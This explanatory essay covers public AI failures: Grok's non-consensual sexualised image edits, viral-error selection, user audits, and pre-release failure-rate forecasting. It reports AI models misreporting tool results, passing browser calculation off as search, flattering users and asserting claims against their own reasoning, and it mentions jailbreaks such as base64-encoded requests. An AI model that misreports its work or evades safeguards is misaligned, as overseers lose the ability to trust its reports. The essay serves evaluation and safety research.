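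The 90% figure stays fixed however many people make the request, because it describes how the chatbot responds to one kind of request. The company could have measured it with a dozen test prompts. Grok's real figure seems to have been high, since AI Forensics found that simple prompts worked and users did not have to get around any safeguards. The failure was rare only while few people thought to request such edits, so it was not a tail failure, in which a model goes wrong once in a million tries.

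Doubling also makes delay very harmful. Half of the requests in the first 15 days of the example arrive on the last day, so stopping the feature one day earlier would prevent half the harm. Real growth has to slow eventually, because another week of doubling would bring 21 million requests a day. X took more than a week after Musk's posts to impose its first broad limit.

### Harm to the people in the pictures

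When a million people look at a screenshot of the glue answer, Google is embarrassed a million times but there is still only one bad answer. Copying the trick was harmless too, since someone who typed the pizza question for fun was most unlikely to use the glue. With Grok, each repetition needed a photograph of somebody. If h is the average harm that one picture does to the person in it, the total is roughly

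Nph,

where N is the number of requests and p the share that produce such a picture. More publicity raised N, and often p as well, because people learned which words worked.

Readers who learn from publicity that an AI's answer is wrong can at least avoid believing it. A woman who read about Grok's sexualised images could do little to protect herself except take her own photographs off X. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualised image of herself on 5 January.

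Most of the people affected were probably not famous. Bouchaud's model identified a public figure in only 6% of images. Fontana and colleagues, who studied a later period, classified 22.7% of the targets as private individuals and most of the rest as celebrities, content creators or other people with some public role. But this breakdown is rough, because their model's labels for a person's role matched those of human annotators only 52% of the time. Its labels for whether a target looked feminine were much more reliable, and about 81% of targets were labelled feminine.

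Because the pictures were public, outsiders could count them. A chatbot that produced the same images in private could have harmed many people before any researcher noticed.

### How X restricted the feature

Around 9 January, X limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026) quotes Grok's account announcing the change on the 9th, but Conger and colleagues date it to the day before. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all afterwards. If subscribers kept requesting images at the same rate, the limit cut the number of images by about 78%. It did not restrict what subscribers could ask for, and AI Forensics complained that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

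On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The statement, quoted by DW, said X also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

These changes worked fairly well on X itself. The share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics, so X had probably added some filters before announcing them. Combined with the 78% cut, that would be a fall of about 96% in the number of such images:

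1 − 0.22 × (10 / 53) ≈ 96%.

At early January's volume, the remaining 4% could still have been around 10,000 images a day. Conger and colleagues noted that Grok also continued to produce pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual content.

The problem continued at a lower level. Fontana and colleagues collected a roughly random sample of public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March and examined the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. A model flagged likely cases, and a person reviewed each one. In about 3% of the 50,041 conversations, a user had explicitly requested a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. The CCDH's 65% is not comparable because it included any sexualised picture, whatever the user had asked for.

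The 3% came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. Suspending accounts might therefore have helped more in March than in early January, when the requests seem to have come from many more people. Users also often combined several small edits to clothing, pose or background. A filter that checks each request separately can miss this, and Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that consider the whole conversation.

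In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were publicly available.

### Who is to blame

xAI has mainly blamed users. On 3 January, Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that xAI was also facing lawsuits at the time that argued the company was responsible.

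xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports a November statement from SpaceXSI, the rocket company's AI subsidiary. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it also does not accept explicit pictures of real people who have not consented. According to the statement, "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool, and the company quickly strengthened its safeguards in response.

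Plain requests were enough to get these pictures, and xAI had been promoting an adult mode for months, so it is hard to accept that users had to *find ways* to misuse Grok, though they certainly deserve blame for asking. Microsoft made a similar defence of Tay in 2016, when it had less experience to learn from. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

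Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to win users and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." X's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January but did not mention the pictures. The announcement shows that the company had something to gain, but not that it intended the abuse.

### Where the proceedings stand

Governments reacted within two weeks of Musk's posts. France opened an investigation on 2 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok by 12 January, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. Virginia and Oregon filed their lawsuits on 23 November under state consumer protection laws, Rankin reported. Before SpaceX listed its shares, it estimated its Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

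Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal case a week later. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that in October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, which include assessing the risk beforehand. The case is still open, and Ofcom has not issued a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

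The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had not announced a decision by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Even if that rating was fair when X wrote it, it could not cover a tool that made such images on request and posted them itself.

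An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule as much as it needs to enforce the old ones.

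## How selection changes the errors people see

Outsiders could count Grok's sexualised pictures, but in most of the other cases, the public saw only the answers that somebody chose to post.

### The cases side by side

| Failure | How frequent | Who found it | Probing? | What made it spread | Test that missed it, or was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, telescope | One answer, but a common kind of error | Astronomers | No | Google's ad, then Reuters | Missing: a fact-check of the ad |
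| Chevrolet dealer, one-dollar car | About 1% of 3,000 attempts, says the supplier | A car shopper, then pranksters | Yes | An easy joke | Unknown; off-topic prompts would have found it |
| DPD, swearing and poem | Unknown | A customer | Yes, after ordinary use failed | A chatbot mocking its own company | Unknown; a check after the update might have found it |
| Air Canada, refund rule | Probably every time someone asked | A customer | No | A tribunal ruling | Missing: a comparison with the linked page |
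| Woolworths, "mother" | Unknown | Callers | No | Strangeness | Missing: a review of old scripts |
| Gemini, historical people | High, on a rare class of prompts | X users | Partly | A political dispute | Several internal reviews |
| AI Overviews, rocks | Hardly anyone asked, but reporters could reproduce it | An unknown user | Probably | Absurdity | Red teaming, samples of typical queries, live trials |
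| AI Overviews, glue | Unknown | An unknown user | Unclear | Absurdity | The same three |
| AI Overviews, "disregard" | High, on a few words | X users | No | A familiar tool had stopped working | Missing: a rerun of old searches |
| AI Overviews, ordinary errors | 9% on hard trivia | People who knew the answer | No | Hardly spread | Unknown; Google publishes no error rate |
| GPT-4o, flattery | Common in everyday answers | Ordinary users | Partly | Ridicule, and others saw it too | Offline evaluations and an A/B test |
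| Grok, undressing people | High, on plain requests | X users | Deliberate misuse | Public replies that others copied | Unknown; a dozen prompts would have found it |

How widely an AI error spreads is a poor guide to how often it happens. Some of these failures hit ordinary users every day, while one came from a question that practically nobody had asked. Even on a low estimate, AI Overviews make tens of millions of ordinary errors a day, yet the row for those errors is the only one where the failures hardly spread.

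People were probing the AI in roughly half of the rows. Nearly all of the cases in the table are famous, and probing is good at producing famous failures, so we can't conclude that half of all AI failures come from probing.

### A model of selection

Three things determine how often the public sees a given type of failure. For type i, let q_i be the share of all queries that could cause it, and f_i the share of those queries that do. Let s_i be the chance that someone notices and posts such a failure and that the post then spreads widely. The type's share of all viral failures is

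q_i f_i s_i / (q_1 f_1 s_1 + q_2 f_2 s_2 + …).

The same formula without the s terms gives the type's share of all *errors*. Selection changes the mix of errors people see whenever s differs between types, and s can differ enormously.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers. It makes 500,000 dull errors, such as a wrong opening date for a museum. Another 1,000 errors are plausible and dangerous, such as advice to clean a washing machine with bleach and vinegar. Ten are absurd, such as advice to eat rocks.

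| Type | Errors | Chance that each goes viral | Expected viral failures | Share of all errors | Share of viral failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 500,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.05 | 99.8% | 2% |
| Plausible and dangerous | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 5% |
| Absurd | 10 | 1 in 5 | 2 | 0.002% | 93% |

Dangerous errors are 100 times as common as absurd ones, but the public sees 20 absurd errors for every dangerous one.

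Now suppose the company halves the number of dull errors. The chatbot's overall error rate falls from 5.0% to 2.5%, a large improvement for its users. The expected number of viral failures falls by only about 1%, from 2.15 to 2.125, so people who follow the chatbot through screenshots wouldn't notice. If the company instead prevents five of the ten absurd errors, the error rate stays at 5.0% but viral failures fall by 47%, so a company that judged its product by the headlines would choose this fix.

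In this example, an absurd error is 2 million times as likely to go viral as a dull one. That sounds extreme, but the chances at each step multiply, so a few large gaps are enough:

| Step | Dull error | Absurd error |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices it | 1 in 1,000 | Always |
| The user posts it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| The post spreads widely | 1 in 10 | 2 in 5 |
| All three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 |

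These chances are invented, like the totals, and a one-in-ten chance of spreading is high for any post. But the shares depend only on the ratios between types, so they would stay the same if every post were ten times less likely to spread.

The model treats s as fixed, although a second answer about glue is less surprising than the first. It also leaves out faked screenshots, which people can make without querying the AI or seeing it fail.

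### How probing changes the mix of queries

Selection begins before the AI answers, because people also choose what to ask. Someone who wants a popular screenshot will try questions that seem likely to produce a funny mistake, rather than asking when a museum opened. This probing raises q for the types of failure where f and s are already high.

Suppose one of the ten absurd answers goes viral and people send 10,000 extra queries like it. If 1% of these fail, there are 100 more absurd errors, for a total of 110. Suppose also that the joke is wearing thin, so that each now has a 1 in 20 chance of going viral instead of 1 in 5. The expected number of viral failures is

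0.05 + 0.1 + 110 / 20 = 5.65,

which is more than two and a half times as many as before. Meanwhile, the chatbot's overall error rate *falls* very slightly, from 5.010% to 5.006%, because the probing queries fail less often than ordinary ones. A company could honestly report a steady error rate during the worst week of its product's life.

Probing is also getting easier. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to look for failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without help from AI agents. The agents suggested what to try, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. On average, 4.0% of attempts found a failure without help and 14.2% with it. If attempts were independent, someone making ten would find at least one failure about 34% of the time alone and 78% with help.

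The AI's suggestions introduced people to new kinds of attack, but could also narrow what they tried next. Many participants made few changes to the AI's judgments of what counted as a failure, so any failure it tends to overlook would become harder to find, however many people were searching.

### What people share

None of the main studies of what spreads online looked at AI errors, but several measured qualities that viral AI errors have. The best known, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), concerns surprise. It traced about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, all about claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them. True claims took about six times as long to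 reach 1,500 people as false ones.

To find out why, the researchers compared the claims with a sample of the tweets users had been exposed to in the 60 days before retweeting. False claims differed from those tweets more than true claims did, and drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers do not say that novelty caused the retweets.

A genuine screenshot of a wrong AI answer is true news, because the AI did write it. The 70% figure applies directly only to faked screenshots, and it suggests they may spread more easily than real ones. The findings on novelty and surprise seem more widely relevant. The sample is also skewed by selection, though, because fact-checkers choose which claims to investigate and presumably ignore dull ones.

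The evidence on negativity is larger but more mixed. In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) used a dataset of 579 million social-media posts and matched 95,282 articles from four British and American news sites with the posts that linked to them. Negative articles got 91% more shares than comparable articles. The gap was 98% on Facebook and 34% on Twitter. Some earlier studies found the reverse, including one of Dutch news in which positivity predicted sharing better than negativity did. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* reports that each positive word in a tweet about a research article was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words had no clear association with retweets.

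All of these findings are correlations. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) provides experimental evidence. It draws on an archive of 22,743 trials in which the website Upworthy showed different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%. Words linked to anger had no clear effect, and words linked to fear reduced clicks.

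Robertson and colleagues point out that clicking is private, whereas people share things partly to show others who they are. That may be why outrage matters more in studies of sharing. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, pooled 27 studies covering 4.8 million messages and found that each word expressing a moral emotion was associated with 12% more sharing. The original study found 20%, and a replication with 849,266 messages found 15%, so the effect looks real but smaller than it first seemed. Burton, Cruz and Hahn argue in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* that correlations and significance tests are poorly suited to such noisy data, an objection that pooling more correlations only partly answers.

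The press adds another filter. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, research has long found that newsrooms favour events that are negative, large and unexpected. A strange AI error becomes a larger event once it spreads online, so it makes a better story than it did when one user saw it.

Surprise probably explains more about viral AI errors than negativity does. People shared the glue answer and the DPD poem because they were funny. Outrage better explains why Grok and the Gemini pictures spread. A study that counts negative words might not classify "AI tells people to eat rocks" as negative.

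The effects in this research are also far too small to explain the millionfold differences in the invented example. The largest is roughly a doubling, which is closer to the fourfold gap between existing posts at the last step. If absurd errors are vastly over-represented in what the public sees, most of the difference must arise earlier, when users don't notice an error or don't bother to post it. No study seems to have measured those steps for AI answers, although they probably matter most.

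### How users test a system together

When an error spreads, people sometimes investigate it together. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 17,984 tweets from four such episodes. Two were the tests of Twitter's cropping algorithm and ImageNet Roulette. The third concerned Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as old European paintings and often made people of colour look white. In the fourth, users alleged that the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs, gave women lower credit limits than men.

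The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand according to what each contributed, then trained software to label the rest. The software matched the human labels 88% of the time.

| Episode | Tweets | People | Evidence | Emotional reactions | Passing on information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping | 11,323 | 10,160 | 10% | 69% | 5% | Twitter removed the algorithm |
| ImageNet Roulette | 2,813 | 2,286 | 52% | 13% | 31% | About 600,000 images removed from the dataset |
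| Portrait AI | 1,440 | 1,226 | 73% | 8% | 18% | An apology in the app's description |
| Apple Card | 2,408 | 1,687 | 4% | 0.3% | 85% | A regulator investigated |

Most people in all four audit episodes tweeted just once. In the Twitter case, only 6% posted more than one tweet, and activity peaked three days after Madland's first post. In every case, fewer than 6% of tweets proposed an explanation.

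Twitter's cropping algorithm and Portrait AI drew nearly the same number of tweets with evidence (about 1,100 and 1,040), but the Twitter case drew about 7,800 emotional reactions and Portrait AI only about 120. Twitter dropped its algorithm, while Portrait AI's developer added a note apologizing and promising a fix. Li and colleagues conclude that short, angry tweets can matter as much as careful testing because they attract journalists and officials.

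Four cases can't establish that attention influences which faults companies repair, and there are other explanations. Twitter was a large company whose users were complaining on its own site, whereas Portrait AI appears to be one person's work. Many people who shared their portraits weren't testing anything, which inflates the app's count of "evidence". Still, if attention does have this influence, selection affects how products change as well as what strangers believe about them, because faults too dull to screenshot also go unrepaired.

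Users also need to see each other's results. Shen and colleagues describe how users of the hotel site Booking.com noticed that its ratings didn't match their expectations. They had few ways to talk to one another on the site, so they mostly acted alone. Chatbot users have the same problem because their conversations are private. A user who gets a strange answer can't tell whether anyone else has had it until somebody posts an example.

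Companies need more than screenshots to use such findings. The four industry practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what the testers had covered, how they had produced each failure, and whether it still occurred after a fix. Viral posts usually leave out what else the user tried, including the questions that the system answered well.

### What a viral failure proves

A genuine viral failure proves that the system can fail in that way, which is enough to refute a company's claim that it never does. But it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

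If each failure has a probability s of going viral, then one viral failure suggests very roughly 1/s failures in total. With the probabilities from the invented example, that would be five failures if the error is absurd and 10,000 if it is plausible and dangerous. Outsiders don't know s, so they can't infer the error rate from the screenshot.

This is also a reason to take a dull viral error more seriously than a ridiculous one. Dull errors hardly ever spread, so when one does, either it spread by chance or there are a great many more like it.

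The absence of viral errors proves even less. The hypothetical chatbot makes half a million dull errors, and there is a 95% chance that none of them goes viral.

Sometimes a viral post comes with a claim about a pattern, such as bias against a group. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) explains that one example can't establish a systematic difference, so researchers at Twitter tested the cropping algorithm methodically. For each pair of groups, they drew 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photographs, placed the two pictures side by side and recorded which one the algorithm's crop showed.

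If the algorithm had no preference, it would choose each group 50% of the time. It chose white women in 63.5% of their pairings with Black men, give or take one percentage point. Overall, the algorithm favoured white people over Black people, and favoured women over men more strongly. Twitter users were right about the direction of the racial bias. But in their best-known test, a picture of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell, the algorithm chose McConnell however they arranged it, which gave the impression that it always chose the white face.

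That impression came from how the algorithm worked. It scored every point in a picture by how likely people were to look at it, then centred the crop on the highest score, so a tiny difference between two faces decided the result. Everyone who uploaded the same picture got the same crop. Repeating the test a thousand times would have shown that the result was reproducible for that picture, but not whether it held for others.

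The choice of pictures mattered too. One user ran 92 trials with faces on a plain white background and found that the algorithm favoured *Black* faces. Chance alone could shift a result from 92 trials by about ten percentage points, but Yee and colleagues suspect that the white background caused this, because the algorithm seems to favour high contrast. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds.

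Yee and colleagues found less support for another complaint, that the algorithm cropped pictures to show women's bodies instead of their heads. They checked 100 pictures of each gender that were likely to show most of the body. At most three per gender had a crop that missed the head, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt. With a sample this small, the true rate could be several percent, and even 1% would give people on a site as large as Twitter plenty of bad crops to post. The screenshots could all have been genuine even if the algorithm treated women and men the same.

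The Apple Card complaint began when David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known programmer, tweeted that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar differences, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Li and colleagues classified fewer than 100 tweets as containing evidence. New York's financial regulator then examined data on nearly 400,000 people in the state and found no unlawful discrimination, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). A writer at TechCrunch thought the regulator's methods fell far short of a modern audit, so the finding is open to dispute. The tweets couldn't settle the question either, because couples with equal limits had no reason to post.

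### Inevitable oddities or a lack of control?

Companies and their critics can draw opposite lessons from the same viral failure. After the answers about glue and rocks, Google wrote that with billions of queries a day, "there are bound to be some oddities and errors". By this reasoning, a strange screenshot reflects the size of the audience more than the quality of the product.

The other reading is older than most of these cases. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Scott Alexander wrote an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about the jailbreaks that users were posting. OpenAI had tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from producing offensive or dangerous text, using reinforcement learning with people's ratings as the reward. Users got around this within days. For example, ChatGPT would explain how to hotwire a car if someone wrote the request in base64, a way of encoding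 data as plain text. Alexander concluded that "the world's leading AI companies cannot control their AIs", and that this was bad whether or not one cared about the particular outputs.

He supported this with an experiment in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence. Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate, and determined users could still get violent stories. If every further halving took as many examples, going from one failure in 1,000 to one in a million would take about ten halvings, or 60,000 examples. At that rate, a product with a very large audience would still fail every day.

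Because of selection, a screenshot doesn't show how an AI usually behaves. That point doesn't answer Alexander's argument, because his argument isn't about how often an error occurs. If a company has done its best to make something impossible and a user posts an example, the company has failed, even if it took the user 500 tries.

But his argument covers fewer of the cases than one might expect. It fits the DPD chatbot, which swore just after citing a rule against swearing, but not Woolworths, where a staff member had written the odd lines, or the flattering GPT-4o, which had learned to do what its training rewarded. Both companies got roughly what they had asked for, but they had asked for the wrong thing. Grok is a poor example too, because xAI probably hadn't tried very hard to prevent the pictures.

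Google's reading is weak for a different reason, because a large audience makes it nearly certain that some oddity will appear but doesn't excuse every oddity. Nobody could have foreseen the question about rocks, but a search engine's failure to define "disregard" wasn't bad luck, since it would have failed with a thousand users as well as with 2.5 billion.

The two sides agree that the failure rate will never be zero, but even Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its immediate public-relations problem. He thought the company had probably released ChatGPT partly so that the public would find bad prompts for free. After enough rounds of this, he expected, only a few obsessives would be able to break it. He worried about an AI for which "even one failure would be disastrous", since the method lets failures happen and then trains them away. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*,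 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a related argument about AI far more capable than people, citing OpenAI's 2023 admission that it had no way to control such a system.

So the disagreement is mostly about how much harm a single failure does. One bad answer in 10 million is an excellent record for advice about pizza, but the same rate might be far too high for instructions that could help someone kill a large number of people, whether or not anyone posted a screenshot.

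## Estimating failure rates before release

To decide whether a failure rate such as one in 10 million is acceptable, a company first has to estimate it, preferably before releasing the product. Red teaming can't provide that estimate, and testing on a random sample can do so only for failures common enough to appear in the sample. Researchers have recently worked on making samples more realistic and on estimating the rates of failures that don't appear in them.

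### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI described a method called Deployment Simulation. It takes a real conversation between a user and an existing model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has an unreleased model write the next answer. Because the messages come from real use, their mix of topics, typing errors and half-explained requests should be close to what the new model will face.

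Williams and colleagues pick messages at random and keep everything that came before each one. The new model answers them in a copy of the ChatGPT system, and an automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Another AI model grades each answer for every listed kind of misbehaviour, and the share that fails is the forecast failure rate. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers grade real answers in the same way and compare the actual failure rate with the forecast.

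The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

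The list had 20 categories. Eleven covered forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included misreporting what a tool had returned and claiming to work on a task in the background.

Replayed conversations also don't look like tests, which matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and 99% to 100% of traditional tests.

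### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 deserve the most trust because the researchers pre-registered them, recording their predictions before they looked at the results. The forecasts for earlier models were all retrospective. The researchers first filed forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release, which makes the pre-registration slightly less clean. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April.

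These are five of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misreporting tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts as true when the model's reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

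The second row is impressive because the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The fourth forecast was badly wrong, since it predicted that the rate would halve and the rate rose instead. The last row, for "calculator hacking", has the worst forecast of all 20, which was 21 times too low. Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search.

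The same AI grader produced both the forecasts and the measurements. If the grader misses some kind of bad answer, it will miss those answers both before and after release, so the forecast will still look accurate.

### Does the simulation beat a simple guess?

A company mostly wants to know whether the new model will be worse than the old one. Across three launches, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%).

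Williams and colleagues compared this with a test that OpenAI already used, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test got seven of the 13 right, or 54%. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content. The difficult prompts had produced no failures of this kind from any of the models, so the test couldn't show an increase or a decrease.

The other baseline was much cruder but did much better. It assumes that each rate will stay the same as it was with the previous model. The simulation came closer than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but it was no better overall on the preregistered statistical test (p = 0.66).

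The researchers point out that the simulation won eight of the 11 categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is less convincing than it looks, because selecting those categories guarantees that a guess of "no change" is wrong by at least that factor, and nobody can select them before the release. If each category were a coin flip, the simulation would still win eight or more of the 11 about 11% of the time.

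Still, a company can use the simulation to spot problems before release, including ones nobody was looking for, which it can't do with a guess of "no change". Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they audited a simulated launch of that model. This is only one example, found in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common. But it was also the only new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from those launches.

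### Sources of error and the floor

To find out why some forecasts missed, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4. If the simulation had copied ChatGPT perfectly, its failure rates would have matched the measured ones. They often didn't, and this mismatch explains most of the largest forecast errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI's engineers can improve the simulation, though they can't control what users will ask.

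A better copy would not help with very rare failures. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 answers, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all. Across a billion messages a day, it would happen 5,000 times.

Deployment Simulation is therefore suited to finding faults that show up in everyday answers, such as GPT-4o's flattery, as long as the grader's instructions cover them.

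### Public chats and coding agents

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. The people in these chats got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they typed. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of the chats with five OpenAI models.

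The forecasts were surprisingly accurate given that the chats were two to three years old. Williams and colleagues found that they were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The forecasts were less accurate for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to such work as in the rest. Few people were using chatbots that way in 2023, so WildChat contains few such chats to replay.

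Agents are hard to replay even with private data. An agent may edit files or send requests over a network, and letting an unreleased model do that on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses. When a judge model compared a real run with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model didn't have this access, the figure was 11.6%.

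By September 2026 OpenAI was using the method on much newer models. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also never tried to get around a particular safeguard, compared with a rate of 5% for Sol. A count of zero doesn't prove that the rate is zero, and OpenAI concedes in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

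### Extrapolating from near-failures

Even when no query in a test fails, some come closer to failing than others. Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set.

The researchers start from each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a single try produces the unwanted behaviour. Measuring a p of one in a million by trial would take millions of answers per query. Instead, they choose one particular bad answer and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. This gives the chance of exactly that answer without generating it, but it leaves out the chance of the same bad advice in different words.

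They then convert each p into a score:

score = −log(−log p).

Both logarithms are natural. The inner logarithm puts the probabilities on a scale of orders of magnitude, so that one in a million and one in a billion are clearly different. The outer one stretches the top of the scale so that the score rises without limit as p approaches 1. A forecast score therefore never converts back to a probability above 100%.

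Next, they look at how quickly the queries thin out towards the top. Let S be the share of queries that score above some value s. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of S falls roughly in a straight line:

log S = a × s + b,

where a is negative. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives a reason to expect this. The highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of this shape. The researchers assume that their scores follow that pattern, and they fit the line to the ten highest scores only.

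Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S equals 1/n, so

−log n = a × Q(n) + b,

and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

(The paper prints this last formula with a minus sign in front of b, which doesn't follow from the line above it.) To turn the forecast score back into a probability, compute

p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

### A worked forecast

Suppose a company tests 1,000 queries. The worst 1% of them each fail at least one time in a million, and the worst 0.1% at least one time in 10,000. The real method would use ten points, but two are enough to fix a line. The scores are −2.63 and −2.22, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. The line then continues to queries that the company has never seen:

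| Worst share of queries | n | Score | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | −1.81 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | −1.41 | about 1 in 60, or 1.7% (forecast) |

Readers can quickly check the table by hand. The first two probabilities are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so a tenfold rise in n multiplied the exponent by two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds twice more gives exponents of −2.67 and then −1.78, and 10^−1.78 is 1.7%.

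If the company had sent each of its 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet the forecast is that the worst query among 100,000 fails about once in 60 tries. The sign of b matters greatly, because the formula as printed would have put that rate at 99.6%.

### How accurate the extrapolation is

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on 19 requests for hazardous information about chemistry and biology. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each request. The researchers took sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, using four Anthropic models.

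The log-normal method, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores in the small set, not only the top ten.

| Measure | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst query | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
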